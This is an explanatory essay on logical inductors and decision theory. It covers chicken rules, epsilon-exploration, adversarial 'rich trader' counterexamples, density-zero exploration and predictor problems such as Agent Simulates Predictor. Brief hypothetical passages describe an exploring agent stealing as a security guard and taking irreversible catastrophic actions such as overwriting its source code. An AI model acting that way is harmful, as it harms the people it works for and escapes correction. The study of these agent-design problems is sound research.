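Let p be 0.8. Then χₙ is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 80 cents, and no price seems right. At 30 cents the sentence is true, so a trader can buy a share for 30 cents that pays \$1. At 90 cents it is false, so a trader can sell a worthless share for 90 cents.

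Garrabrant and colleagues prove that Pₙ(χₙ) tends to p. If the price were below p − ε on infinitely many days, a trader could buy on those days, in amounts that fall smoothly to zero as the price approaches p. Every share it bought would eventually pay \$1, because the price was below p. By waiting for each share to pay before buying more, the trader would limit its risk and still gain without bound. If the price were above p + ε on infinitely many days, a trader could profit in the same way by selling. So for every ε, the price is within ε of p on all but finitely many days.

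Each χₙ is still either true or false. The price is slightly below 0.8 on some days and not on others, with no pattern that an efficient trader can use. It cannot settle at exactly 0.8, because every χₙ would then be false, and the prices of an efficiently computable sequence of false sentences tend to 0. The fraction of χₙ that are true returns arbitrarily close to 0.8 infinitely often.

The same theorem covers a program whose output depends on the price of a sentence about that output, though Garrabrant and colleagues do not work through this case:

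```
Aₙ():
    if Pₙ("Aₙ() = 5") < p: return 5
    else: return 10
```

The sentence "Aₙ() = 5" is true exactly when its own price is below p, so it has the property that defines χₙ, and its price tends to p. With p = 0.5, the program takes the 5 when taking the 5 seems less likely than not, and takes the 10 otherwise. This program is a version of the defiant agent that Lloyd and Askell use to argue against prediction. Any confident prediction about it would be wrong, but efficient traders cannot exploit a price close to 0.5.

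With p = 0.01, the program follows a chicken rule for probabilities. It takes the 5 if it is more than 99 per cent sure that it won't, and otherwise takes the 10. The probability that the logical inductor assigns to "Aₙ() = 5" then stays near 0.01, and the program keeps taking the 5 now and then.

A weaker rule, which applies only at probability zero, prevents division by zero but doesn't keep the probability above any fixed minimum, so Benson-Tilsen's worry about the chicken rule is justified in this case. Suppose Aₙ() takes the 5 if the price of "Aₙ() = 5" is exactly 0, and otherwise takes the 10. A trader could buy one share on each day n when the price is close enough to zero, never paying more than 2⁻ⁿ dollars. It would risk at most \$1 in total and collect \$1 for every day on which the price was exactly 0, so there can be only finitely many such days. After the last one, the program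 always takes the 10, and the price of "Aₙ() = 5" stays positive but tends to 0.

### Trust in later prices

A logical inductor also has expectations about its own later prices. Let f(n) be a later day that is not too hard to compute, and let Eₙ stand for the expected value that one calculates from the prices on day n. Then

$$P_n(\varphi_n) - \mathbb{E}_n\big(P_{f(n)}(\varphi_n)\big) \to 0.$$

So once n is large, today's price is close to the inductor's expected value for the later price. For example, the inductor does not price a sentence at 0.3 when its expected price for next week is 0.6.

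There is a stronger form of trust, which Garrabrant and colleagues roughly summarise as

$$P_{\text{now}}\big(\varphi \mid P_{\text{later}}(\varphi) > p\big) \gtrsim p.$$

For example, even if a sentence has a low price today, its probability today conditional on its later price being above 0.95 is at least about 0.95. The exact theorem replaces the sharp cutoff at p with a gradual one, because the sharp version is false. A counterexample is the sentence φ that says "the later price of φ is below 0.5". Given that the later price is at least 0.5, φ is certainly false, but given only that the later price is extremely close to 0.5, the probability of φ is about 0.5.

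Löb's theorem limits PA's ability to prove its own soundness, but a logical inductor over PA can gain a weaker kind of confidence in PA. For any computable function f, the probability it assigns to "PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols" tends to 1 as n grows. The probability it assigns to "PA is consistent" stays strictly between 0 and 1 even in the limit, because PA neither proves nor refutes that sentence. An agent that uses these probabilities therefore never rules out that PA is inconsistent, which matters in environments where the agent gets less utility if it is.

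### How late the guarantees arrive

None of these results guarantees anything about a particular day. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if every price on the 23rd day is changed to 0, because no trader can make an unlimited profit from one bad day. An agent that has to choose between the 5 and the 10 on that day therefore can't rely on the theorems.

There is also no general way to compute how long to wait. Suppose a computable function gave, for each theorem φ and each ε > 0, a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε. A program could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem of PA by running two searches in parallel, one for a proof of the sentence and one for an ε such that the price is at or below 1 − ε on some day after the one the function gives. One of the searches would always succeed, since the limiting price of a sentence that is not a theorem is below 1.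 But no program can decide which sentences are theorems of PA, so no such function exists.

The algorithm is also extremely slow. It finds prices by brute force and cannot focus its computation on the sentences that matter for a decision. Garrabrant and colleagues see it as a theoretical ideal for reasoning about logic, much as Ray Solomonoff's uncomputable method from the 1960s is an ideal for predicting observations. They do not intend it for practical use.

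Some of these limits would apply to any method. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) study functions that give every sentence of arithmetic a probability. They require that every theorem of PA get probability 1, and that when PA proves two sentences mutually exclusive, the probability that one or the other is true equal the sum of their probabilities. They prove that a program can approximate such a function in the limit, but no program can compute one.

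The proof assumes that a computable function of this kind exists and derives a contradiction. A program could go through all the sentences in order and accept either each sentence or its negation, always keeping the joint probability of the accepted sentences above zero. At least one of the two choices must work, and the program could find one that does by computing the probabilities closely enough. The accepted sentences would form a computable, consistent theory that includes PA and settles every question of arithmetic, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out.

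The limiting prices of a logical inductor over PA meet both requirements, so the theorem applies to them. No algorithm could compute them in finite time, so an agent that reasons about all of arithmetic has to act on prices that are still partly incoherent. The agent could still learn the output of one particular program by running that program to the end.

Mercier and colleagues also consider Gaifman's condition, which sets the probability that some number has a property equal to the limit, as n grows, of the probability that one of the first n numbers has it. Together with the other requirements, this forces every true sentence of arithmetic to have probability 1 and every false one probability 0, so no formula of arithmetic can even define the probability function. Logical inductors violate the condition because each sentence "PA has no contradiction of n or fewer symbols" has a limiting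 price of 1, but "PA is consistent" does not.

The daily prices of a logical inductor reflect patterns long before proofs are available. Mercier and colleagues are therefore too harsh in regarding a function that can be computed only in the limit as useless in practice. They object that one doesn't know at any finite stage how close the approximation is, which is a fair complaint when the prices are used for a single decision on a given day.

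### Conditional probabilities for an act not taken

To use these prices, EDT needs conditional probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues use the usual ratio, Pₙ(φ and ψ) / Pₙ(ψ), when it is below 1, and otherwise set the value to 1. The cap is necessary because early prices can be badly incoherent. If "φ and ψ" costs 12 cents while ψ costs only 1 cent, the uncapped ratio would be 12. The value is also 1 when ψ has price zero, so every payoff has probability 1 conditional on an act with price zero.

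Conditioning works well on sentences that PA neither proves nor refutes. If one conditions every day's prices on ψ, the result is a logical inductor for PA with ψ added. As Garrabrant and colleagues note, it helps that a logical inductor never gives an undecided sentence a limiting price of 0. But if A() returns 5, then PA refutes "A() = 10", and adding that sentence to PA makes the theory inconsistent. Once the deductive process reveals the inconsistency, no assignment of truth values fits the theorems, so traders' shares can't be valued. No trader then counts as exploiting the market, so any prices satisfy the criterion and the theorem about conditioning holds trivially.

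One might hope that the prices are at least sensible before the refutation arrives. Suppose that Uₙ() runs a long computation before it pays 10 for the 10, so that the proof of this payoff is a long way off. On day n the prices might be:

| Sentence | Price |
|---|---|
| Aₙ() = 10 | 0.0010 |
| Aₙ() = 10 and Uₙ() = 10 | 0.0002 |
| Aₙ() = 10 and Uₙ() = 0 | 0.0008 |

The last price should be 0, so it is wrong by less than a tenth of a cent. But given that the agent takes the 10, the probability of getting nothing is 0.8 and the expected payoff is only \$2, so the agent takes the 5. A trader that sold the overpriced share would earn almost nothing, and if such errors shrink fast enough from day to day, its total profit stays bounded. The logical induction criterion therefore allows such errors. A trader can also sustain a false conditional probability by betting on it, since the agent never takes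 the action that would prove the trader wrong.

The guarantees make differences between prices shrink to zero, but a ratio of two prices can stay wrong if both prices also shrink to zero. This could not happen if the price of "Aₙ() = 10" always stayed above some fixed minimum, such as 0.01. PA proves that "Aₙ() = 10" is equivalent to "Aₙ() = 10 and Uₙ() = 10", so their prices would approach each other. The ratio of the second price to the first, which is the probability of getting 10 given that the agent takes the 10, would then tend to 1.

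## Exploration as a source of evidence about untaken actions

An agent can apply EDT to the prices of a logical inductor. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, defines such an agent for an endless series of five-and-ten problems, one a day:

```
Uₙ():
    return Aₙ() / 10

Aₙ():
    if Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 5) > Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 10): return 5
    else: return 10
```

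Taking the 10 is now worth 1 and taking the 5 is worth 0.5. Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = a) is the expected payoff conditional on act a, calculated from the prices on day n. Garrabrant and colleagues define the expected value of a quantity between 0 and 1 as

$$\mathbb{E}_n(U_n) \;=\; \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \frac{1}{n}\, P_n\big(U_n > i/n\big),$$

and the conditional version uses conditional prices instead. For example, if n is 10 and the inductor is sure that Uₙ is 0.5, then the first five sentences, from "Uₙ > 0" to "Uₙ > 0.4", have price 1 and the rest have price 0, so the sum is 0.5. The more familiar method multiplies each possible value by its probability and adds up the results. But an inductor that has not yet learned that Uₙ has only one value might give several values a high price, and the total could then exceed 1.

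Garrabrant shows that with some logical inductors, this agent ends up taking the 5 every day, although we would hope for it to take the 10 on all but finitely many days.

### A trader whose bets never take effect

The counterexample is a logical inductor much like the standard one, except that a single trader starts with most of the money. The logical induction criterion allows this because it doesn't restrict how much money each trader starts with.

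The rich trader makes conditional bets, which have no effect if their condition turns out false. Sam Eisenstat notes in a comment under Garrabrant's post that one can build such bets from ordinary shares. Suppose "Aₙ = 10" costs 2 cents and "Aₙ = 10 and Uₙ = 1" costs 0.2 cents, so the conditional probability of a payoff of 1 is 0.1. To bet that the 10 pays badly, the trader sells one share of the second sentence and buys a tenth of a share of the first. The sale brings in 0.2 cents and the purchase costs 0.2 cents, so the trader pays nothing on the day. The result depends on what the agent does:

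| What happens | Share sold | Tenth of a share bought | Trader's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent takes the 5 | \$0 | \$0 | \$0 |
| The agent takes the 10 and gets 0 | \$0 | +\$0.10 | +\$0.10 |
| The agent takes the 10 and gets 1 | −\$1 | +\$0.10 | −\$0.90 |

The second row cannot happen, because the 10 always pays 1. The bet can only lose money or have no effect.

The trader makes enough of these bets to push the expected payoff of the 10 down to about 0, and uses accurate bets to hold the expected payoff of the 5 at about 0.5, so the agent takes the 5. The trader loses nothing and can do the same the next day. Other traders may bet that the 10 would pay 1, but they have too little money to move the prices much. Their bets have no effect either, so they never win money from the rich trader.

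This assumes that the deductive process reveals each day's result before the next day, so the trader can bet the same money again. If results take longer, Garrabrant applies the same trick to days that are further apart.

The counterexample shows only that some logical inductors lead the agent to take the 5. Eisenstat says the behaviour of logical inductors is hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often have to consider the worst case, such as a hostile trader with enough money. Eisenstat expects problems found this way to correspond to real problems in superintelligent agents, but says the question is difficult.

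### Why being unsure is not enough

A reader suggested adding wealthy traders before each decision to keep the price of every act above some minimum ε. Eisenstat replied that the rich trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the 10, whatever the market predicts. The suggested prices would also be exploitable, because if the agent always took the 5, a trader could sell a share of "Aₙ = 10" for ε every day and never have to pay out.

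Uncertainty can fail to help even when it is justified, as Soares and Fallenstein's cosmic ray example shows. Nate Soares gives a version with figures in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017). An agent can take \$1 or \$100. A cosmic ray has a tiny chance of striking its brain and making it do the opposite of what it otherwise would, after which it would need a \$1,000 hospital visit. The agent knows that it will take the \$100 if and only if the ray strikes. An EDT agent calculates that taking the \$100 means a net loss of \$900, so it takes the \$1.

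The agent's belief about itself is true because acting on the belief makes it true. However rare cosmic rays are, the agent has been struck in every case in which it takes the \$100. A CDT agent would take the \$100, so nobody could truthfully tell it that only a cosmic ray would make it do so.

The EDT agent's estimate improves if it sometimes takes the other act for a reason that has nothing to do with damage. In Soares's example, suppose that the ray makes the agent take the \$100 with probability r, and that the agent also takes it at random, while undamaged, with probability ε. The expected value of taking the \$100 is then

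$$\frac{100\,\varepsilon - 900\,r}{\varepsilon + r},$$

which exceeds \$1 once ε is more than about nine times r. If the chance of a ray is one in a million, taking the \$100 at random once in 100,000 decisions is enough.

### Epsilon-exploration

Epsilon-exploration means taking each available act with a small fixed probability ε, whatever the estimates say. Garrabrant's version adds two lines to the agent and needs no random numbers:

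```
Aₙ():
    if Pₙ("Aₙ = 5") < ε:  return 5
    if Pₙ("Aₙ = 10") < ε: return 10
    if Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 5) > Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 10): return 5
    else: return 10
```

The new lines are a chicken rule for probabilities. If the agent stopped taking the 10, the price of "Aₙ = 10" would fall below ε, and the second line would make the agent take the 10 again. So the agent takes the 10 infinitely often. The price also cannot keep falling well below ε, for the same reason as in the earlier program with p = 0.01.

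The rich trader now loses money every time the agent takes the 10, because the trader's bets against the 10 then take effect. At the prices in the table, it loses 90 cents on each bet, and more if it has pushed the expected payoff of the 10 closer to 0. The trader has a limited amount of money, so it cannot do this forever.

The price of "Aₙ = 10" now stays near or above ε, so small errors in other prices have little effect on the ratio. The expected payoff of taking the 10 tends to 1, and that of taking the 5 tends to 0.5. From some day on, the agent takes the 5 only when the first line applies, which happens on about a fraction ε of days. With ε = 0.01, its average payoff is about 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.995.

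Garrabrant's exact claim is that the lower density of days on which the agent takes the 5 is at most ε. The fraction of such days so far therefore keeps returning to about ε or less, but it may not stay there, because exploration can come in long runs. A theorem by Garrabrant and colleagues gives a stronger result when feedback is good. It applies to a series of days far enough apart for a polynomial-time program to work out each day's result before the next. On such a series, the average difference between price and truth tends to 0, so the fraction of those days on which the agent explores tends to ε.

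A smaller ε means fewer bad choices but less reliable estimates. *Musings on Exploration*, a forum post critical of the method, points out that conditioning on an unlikely event magnifies errors. An agent with a smaller ε therefore needs more accurate prices and may have to wait longer for them.

### Exploration the agent cannot foresee

Suppose the agent explored on every hundredth day instead. The inductor would learn this pattern, and the price of "Aₙ = 10" would tend to 0 on all other days. The rich trader could then bet against the 10 only on the other days. On exploration days, the agent would take the 10 and get 1, but the trader would have no bets in effect and would lose nothing. The agent would keep taking the 5 on the other days.

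Demski and Garrabrant give the general reason. If an agent can tell that it is not about to explore, it can treat its situation as different from those in which it explored, so it need not apply what it learned from exploring. Exploration may be the only source of evidence about some actions.

One proposal is that an agent that becomes too sure of one act should take another, and Garrabrant's two extra lines implement this. The agent takes the 5 by exploration only on days when the inductor prices that act below ε. If the inductor could confidently predict such a day, the price would be high and the agent would not explore. An efficient trader that could identify exploration days in advance would buy shares until the price rose above ε. The inductor's failure to predict the agent therefore serves as a source of randomness.

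*An environment for studying counterfactuals* discusses a variant called early exploration, which uses the prices from an early stage of the inductor to decide whether to explore. Later stages can compute what the early stage decided. If they find that the agent will not explore, the untaken act has negligible probability again. The agent can still use the early prices, but it must then ignore whatever it has learned since. In the post's simplified model of this choice, an agent receives prior beliefs and an observation that reveals, among other things, whether it will explore. The agent can calculate the value of every act if it ignores the observation, but this wastes information, and if it updates instead, some acts get probability zero.

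### Disasters and irreversible acts

The chicken rule never makes an agent with a sound proof system take a worse action, because the agent never finds a proof that triggers the rule. An exploring agent, however, sometimes takes actions it considers worse. In the five-and-ten problem it occasionally loses half a unit of utility this way, but Garrabrant notes that exploration could be disastrous for an agent that makes many different decisions. If exploration behaves like an independent random choice with ε = 0.01, an agent that faces the same dangerous option 100 times has about a 63 per cent chance of taking it at least once.

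If the world contains irreversible traps, exploring forever guarantees a catastrophe. *Musings on Exploration* gives the examples of launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downwards near the ground, and overwriting one's source code with random bits. The post argues that the logical inductor setting hides this problem by giving each round a separate payoff, so that no action can ruin later rounds. *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* similarly argues that exploring enough to guarantee strong performance in the limit is enough to kill an agent in any environment that is even minimally difficult and dangerous. The post about that paper recommends that a person or some other trusted party explore on the agent's behalf.

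*Musings on Exploration* argues for an agent that explores only when it expects the information to be worth more than what it loses by exploring. The post's model of such an agent is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. But the post concedes that AIXI can get stuck too. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed that AIXI can start with a strong belief that departing from some fixed series of actions will send it to hell. It then follows the series forever and never tests the belief, just as the agent that takes the 5 never tests the rich trader's bets. The post suggests letting a human choose whenever the agent suspects a trap, which moves the problem to someone who may know more.

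It is also unclear how exploration helps an agent that has only one decision to make. Gamblers who play several slot machines repeatedly have good reason to try them all, because what they learn early on is useful later. A commenter on *An environment for studying counterfactuals* calls exploration in a one-off problem a hack whose only purpose is to make the estimates well defined, and thinks the natural uncertainty of an agent that has not finished thinking should be enough. But after many rounds of taking the 5, Garrabrant's first agent has almost no such uncertainty left, so a theory that relies on this uncertainty would have to explain why the agent should still have some.

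A comment under *Musings on Exploration* defends exploration in one-off problems by arguing that the evidence comes mostly from other agents. An agent with a brain of size 10¹⁰⁰⁰ can simulate one with a brain of size 10⁹⁹⁹ in the same situation and learn from what happens when the smaller agent explores. This fits the formal set-up, in which A₁, A₂ and so on are separate programs that can each face a single decision. Each program would still have some chance of taking a disastrous action when it explores. The post's author replied that learning from others does not make an agent explore any less.

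### Exploration that becomes rarer

An agent could reduce its losses by exploring less and less often. *Density zero exploration*, which credits the idea to Garrabrant, requires the probability of exploring to tend to 0, so that the agent's choices become nearly optimal. But the agent must also explore often enough in total that any trader that keeps betting against a good act runs out of money.

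Exploring with probability 2⁻ⁿ on day n meets only the first requirement. The probabilities add up to 1, so the agent explores only finitely many times, and a rich enough trader survives. A probability of 1/n looks better because the expected number of explorations, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit. But it grows slowly, reaching about 7.5 after a thousand days and 14.4 after a million.

However, a trader can bet against a good act on only some days. On days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the exploration probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which again add up to 1. If those days are especially important, the agent can go wrong on nearly all of them forever. When exploration depends on a price, as in Garrabrant's agent, a second trader can even prevent exploration on these days by keeping the price of the neglected act just above 1/n. The shares it buys are worthless, but they are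 so cheap that its total loss stays bounded.

The solution is to give every set of days that a trader could pick out its own share of exploration. Traders are efficient programs, so only efficiently computable infinite sets matter. Choose a computable probability distribution p that gives each such set X a positive probability. Let Xₙ be 1/k if day n is the k-th day in X, and 0 if day n is not in X. On day n, the agent explores with probability

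$$\sum_X p(X)\,X_n.$$

On the k-th day of X, the exploration probability is at least p(X)/k, and these amounts add up to infinity. The daily probability still tends to 0, because every Xₙ does and the weights p(X) add up to 1. For example, suppose the set of powers of two has weight 0.001. On day 2¹⁰⁰, the agent explores with probability at least 0.00001, compared with about 10⁻³⁰ if it used 1/n. A trader that tried to keep the price above these higher probabilities would eventually run out of money.

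This works only if acts have short-term effects. If an act would destroy everything of value forever, the agent must never take it, but the second requirement forces the agent to take every act infinitely often.

*A difficulty with density zero exploration* found a gap in the obvious proof that the agent explores infinitely often on each set. The proof considers a trader that sells shares in the sentence "the agent explores today". If the price is about 1/k on the k-th day of the set and the agent explores only finitely many times, the trader earns about 1/k each day. These earnings add up to an unlimited profit, which the logical induction criterion rules out.

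But the trader may have to wait a long time to learn whether the agent explored. Until then, each share it has sold might cost it \$1, so selling every day could expose it to unlimited debt. If it waits for each result before selling again, it may earn too little. For example, if the result for day k arrives only on day 2k, the trader can sell on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and it earns at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. Constant exploration avoids this problem because the trader earns about ε per sale however long it waits.

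The author later added an update that largely withdraws the objection. It is enough for the set to contain an efficiently computable series of days spaced so that each day's result arrives before the next day in the series. This is the good feedback condition in Garrabrant and colleagues' theorem. The series is itself one of the sets X, so it has its own share of exploration, and the trader can earn about p(X)/k on its k-th day without holding more than one unsettled sale at a time. These earnings sum to infinity, so the agent must explore infinitely often on the series, and therefore on the larger set. The days in the series may be very far apart, so the condition allows for long delays.

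### When a proof can replace exploration

Slepnev commented under Garrabrant's post that proof-based agents, such as modal UDT, take the 10 without a separate chicken rule, which suggests that the trouble comes from replacing proofs with approximate probabilities. Eisenstat agreed that ideas from the proof-based setting solve this particular example. This requires the inductor to give price 1 to everything the deductive process has already proved, and its prices each day to follow the rules of propositional logic for "and", "or" and "not".

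From the text of Uₙ(), one can quickly prove "if Aₙ = 10 then Uₙ = 1". That sentence then has price 1, so "Aₙ = 10 and Uₙ = 0" must have a price of exactly 0, and the rich trader can no longer keep that price slightly too high. The probability of a payoff of 1, given that the agent takes the 10, is now 1, however unlikely that action is. If "Aₙ = 10" has a price of exactly 0, Garrabrant and colleagues' convention sets every probability conditional on it to 1, so the expected payoff is again 1. Taking the 5 has an expected payoff of 0.5, so the agent takes the 10 without any exploration.

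Eisenstat says the example was only meant to illustrate decisions in which the agent lacks the computing power to prove the payoffs of its actions and must generalise from other cases. Suppose Uₙ() has to run a long computation before it returns 1 for taking the 10. The inductor can learn from earlier computations to expect this result, so the price of "if Aₙ = 10 then Uₙ = 1" tends to 1. But while that price is even slightly below 1, the estimate for the 10 can still be badly wrong if the price of "Aₙ = 10" is very low, as in the earlier example with a long computation. Exploration prevents this by keeping the price of "Aₙ = 10" from shrinking, though its evidence can mislead when the payoff depends on whether others can predict the action. Eisenstat expects that decisions in which the agent cannot prove the payoffs will need new ideas.

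## When the payoff depends on how the agent was predicted

An exploring agent gets its evidence about an unusual action from the times it took that action unpredictably. This does no harm in the five-and-ten problem, because the 10 is worth the same whether or not anyone predicted the choice. But if other people or programs respond to what they expect the agent to do, taking an action once by surprise can have very different results from taking it routinely.

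Demski and Garrabrant imagine an exploring agent that applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer wants someone who wouldn't steal the goods even if they could get away with it, and is either an excellent judge of character or able to read the applicant's source code. Stealing may be profitable as a rare act of exploration, because the interviewer may be unable to foresee it or may see little point in punishing a one-off anomaly in a world where everyone explores. But if the agent learns from its rare thefts that stealing is profitable and begins to steal routinely, it will look untrustworthy and won't get the job.

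Garrabrant points out that an exploring agent can arrive at the same action either because it had the best estimate or because the exploration clause took effect. These two routes take different amounts of computing time and can differ in how predictable they are to others.

### A predictor that knows only what the agent knows

Garrabrant's formal example keeps the exploring agent from the five-and-ten problem and changes the payoff to

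$$U_n = \frac{A_n + 100\cdot P_n(A_n = 5)}{1000}.$$

The payoff is measured in thousandths. Taking the 10 instead of the 5 adds 5, and having been expected to take the 5 adds up to 100. This is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent's own logical inductor makes the prediction, so the predictor has exactly as much information as the agent.

With ε = 0.01, the price of "Aₙ = 5" is about 0.99 if the agent nearly always takes the 5, and about 0.01 if it nearly always takes the 10. The payoffs, in thousandths, are then:

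| What the agent usually does | Price of "Aₙ = 5" | Payoff for taking the 5 | Payoff for taking the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the 5 | 0.99 | 104 | 109 |
| Takes the 10 | 0.01 | 6 | 11 |

The agent would do well to keep taking the 5, which pays 104 a day. But when it explores by taking the 10, the inductor has not predicted this, so the price of "Aₙ = 5" stays at 0.99 and the agent gets 109. The agent learns that the 10 pays more and starts to take it regularly. The price then falls, and both payoffs fall with it. On any given day the 10 still pays 5 more than the 5, so the agent's estimates never favor switching back. It ends up taking the 10 about 99 per cent of the time, for 11 a day.

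The agent correctly estimates that taking the 10 pays more, whatever the price is on a given day. The inductor can look up that price before the agent acts, so the price is the same in Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 5) and Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 10), and the two estimates differ only by the difference between 5 and 10. EDT recommended taking both boxes for the same reason in Neal's version of Newcomb's problem, where participants knew which group they belonged to. But a program that returned 5 every day would do far better, because the price would approach 1 and the program would get about 105.

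Bell, Linsefors and colleagues prove a related limit for value-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from experience how valuable its actions are. Such an agent can settle on a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, only if the actions it chooses are the best ones available given that it has that policy. Always taking the 5 does not meet this condition, because an agent that everyone expects to take the 5 would get more by taking the 10.

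Garrabrant describes the same failure in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that tries to imitate the agent and has about the same computing power. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose also that the imitator assigns probability q to the agent cooperating, and cooperates with that same probability. The agent then expects 2q from cooperating and 1 + 2q from defecting.

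If the agent starts out cooperating, q is about 0.99. When the agent explores by defecting, the imitator doesn't predict this and usually cooperates, so the agent averages 2.98 from defecting, compared with 1.98 from cooperating. The agent therefore learns to defect. The imitator learns to defect too, q falls to about 0.01, and the agent ends up with about 1 a round. The agent treats the imitator's growing tendency to defect as independent of its own choices.

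The agent would do better against an exact copy, which would explore at the same times. Each exploratory defection would then meet a defection and yield a payoff of 1, so the agent would learn to cooperate for a payoff of 2. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent should regard exact copies as fully under its "logical control", and that this control falls off sharply for programs that are merely similar. They don't know how to make this precise. The imitator is an example of how sharply control can fall off, since it matches the agent's habits almost perfectly but none of its exploration.

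### Agent Simulates Predictor

Giving the agent more computing power than the predictor doesn't help, and it can make matters worse. In Gary Drescher's Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor lacks the computing power to run the agent's program, so it relies on general facts about how the agent decides. The agent, however, can run the predictor's program and see what it forecast.

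Once the agent has computed the forecast, it treats the forecast as a known fact, with the same probability whichever act it conditions on, so taking both boxes gains an extra \$1,000. The predictor can follow this reasoning without running the agent, so it leaves the opaque box empty. The agent correctly works out that the box is empty, takes both boxes and gets \$1,000. If it had not been able to compute the forecast, it might have treated the forecast as depending on its choice, taken one box and received the million.

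*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives a formal version using Slepnev's model. The model uses PA and ZFC (the standard axioms of set theory), and ZFC can prove that PA is sound. The agent searches much as modal UDT does, starting with a payoff of \$1,001,000, and takes both boxes by default.

In the favourable case, the agent uses ZFC with a limit on proof length, and the predictor looks for a proof in PA of what the agent does. The agent can prove that the predictor fills the box exactly when the agent takes one box. If PA proves that the agent takes one box, then it does, because PA is sound. Conversely, if the agent takes one box, PA can prove it by tracing the agent's run, which always ends. So the agent proves that taking one box pays \$1,000,000. If ZFC is consistent, the agent cannot prove that either act pays more, so it takes one box and gets the million.

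If the systems are swapped, the predictor uses ZFC with a limit on proof length and the agent uses PA. PA cannot prove that ZFC is sound, so the agent has no general argument that the forecast will be right. It can only trace the predictor's run to the end, and it takes both boxes whatever the trace shows. If the trace shows a full box, PA proves that taking both pays \$1,001,000. If it shows an empty box, the best provable payoff is \$1,000, again for taking both. ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes both boxes, so the predictor finds it and leaves the box empty.

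A comment under the post suggests that taking both boxes may be right for an agent that doesn't know whether the predictor's system is consistent. The commenter still finds it worrying that PA proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 0" without also proving "if A() = 1 then U() = 1,000,000". On the commenter's reasoning, PA should have proved neither statement, because the agent doesn't know enough about the predictor, or both, because of a spurious proof.

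An answer to the forum question *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem?* traces the problem to bargaining. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. A human plays against a program that can simulate the human completely. The human knows little about the program except that it predicts very well, and so writes 9. The program predicts this and its best reply is 1, so it gets \$1 to the human's \$9 despite being the better predictor.

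The person who asked the question suspects that Agent Simulates Predictor is unfair because the prediction depends on the complexity of the agent's program as well as on its choice. The predictor may make mistakes about a program that is too complex for it. In the usual Newcomb's problem, only the agent's choice affects the prediction. Another answer defends the problem using a long series of rounds in which the predictor is a logical inductor that knows how all the earlier rounds went. It will learn to predict any agent that follows a regular policy, so only the agent's policy matters, not its source code. This is a good defence for repeated problems, and the exploring agent still fails in them.

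### Letting the predictor see the exploration

The exploring agent goes wrong because the predictor cannot foresee its exploration, so an obvious fix is to explore predictably. *Predictable Exploration* finds two difficulties with this idea.

The first shows up in Garrabrant's example. If the agent takes the 5 on every hundredth day and the 10 on all others, then once the inductor has learned the pattern, the agent gets about 105 on each hundredth day and about 10 on the rest. Comparing the two kinds of day shows that an agent does better if it is one that takes the 5. But the agent compares the two acts on the same day, and exploration that its inductor can foresee leaves the estimate for the other act unreliable. The agent needs exploration that the predictor can foresee and its own inductor cannot, which is impossible in this example because the inductor is the predictor.

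The second difficulty arises in games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an opponent that can see that the agent is about to cooperate may defect. With the payoffs above, the agent then gets 0 if it predictably cooperates and 1 if it predictably defects, so it learns to defect.

The post proposes to solve the second difficulty by having the agent explore policies instead of single acts. One such policy, NicerBot, cooperates with a probability slightly higher than its estimate of the other player's probability of cooperating. If the margin is 0.01, an opponent that never cooperates gets 1.02 on average, and one that cooperates 99 per cent of the time gets 2.01. An opponent that understands the policy therefore has good reason to cooperate, and the agent can learn that being NicerBot is beneficial. When two NicerBots meet, each tries to cooperate a little more than the other, which drives both towards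 full cooperation.

According to the post, this doesn't work against everyone. Agents that apply EDT or CDT to a logical inductor's prices will still defect, because they treat NicerBot's estimate of them as already settled. A shrewder opponent might defect against NicerBot to teach the agent to adopt an even more generous policy.

To address the first difficulty, the post proposes exploring early and letting the early stage of the inductor make the whole decision. That stage cannot predict the exploration, but other programs that run for longer can compute and respond to it. The early stage can still benefit from later computation by choosing a policy that specifies how to use the later prices.

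Demski, under the forum name abramdemski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, gives a precise version. Let f(n) be a day much earlier than n, such as log n. To make decision n, the agent proceeds as follows:

1. Run the inductor up to day f(n).
2. Use the prices of that day to estimate the expected utility conditional on each available policy, and choose the best policy. When exploring, choose one at random instead.
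3. Run the inductor up to day n, and take the action that the chosen policy recommends given the prices of day n.

Sentences that mention n itself may be too long for the early market to have priced yet. The estimates in step 2 are therefore about an unspecified decision whose early stage falls on the same day.

In the inductor version of Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent can compute the prices of day n, but the predictor can compute only those of an earlier day g(n). If f(n) is sufficiently small compared with g(n), the predictor has time to compute that the agent is exploring the policy of taking one box, and it fills the box. The early stage doesn't yet have the forecast, so it can learn that the forecast varies with the policy, and it chooses to take one box. If the predictor fills the box whenever it assigns one-boxing a probability of at least 95 per cent, the agent can do slightly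 better by taking both boxes almost 5 per cent of the time, for an average payoff of about \$1,000,050. By the same reasoning, the agent would take the 5 in Garrabrant's example.

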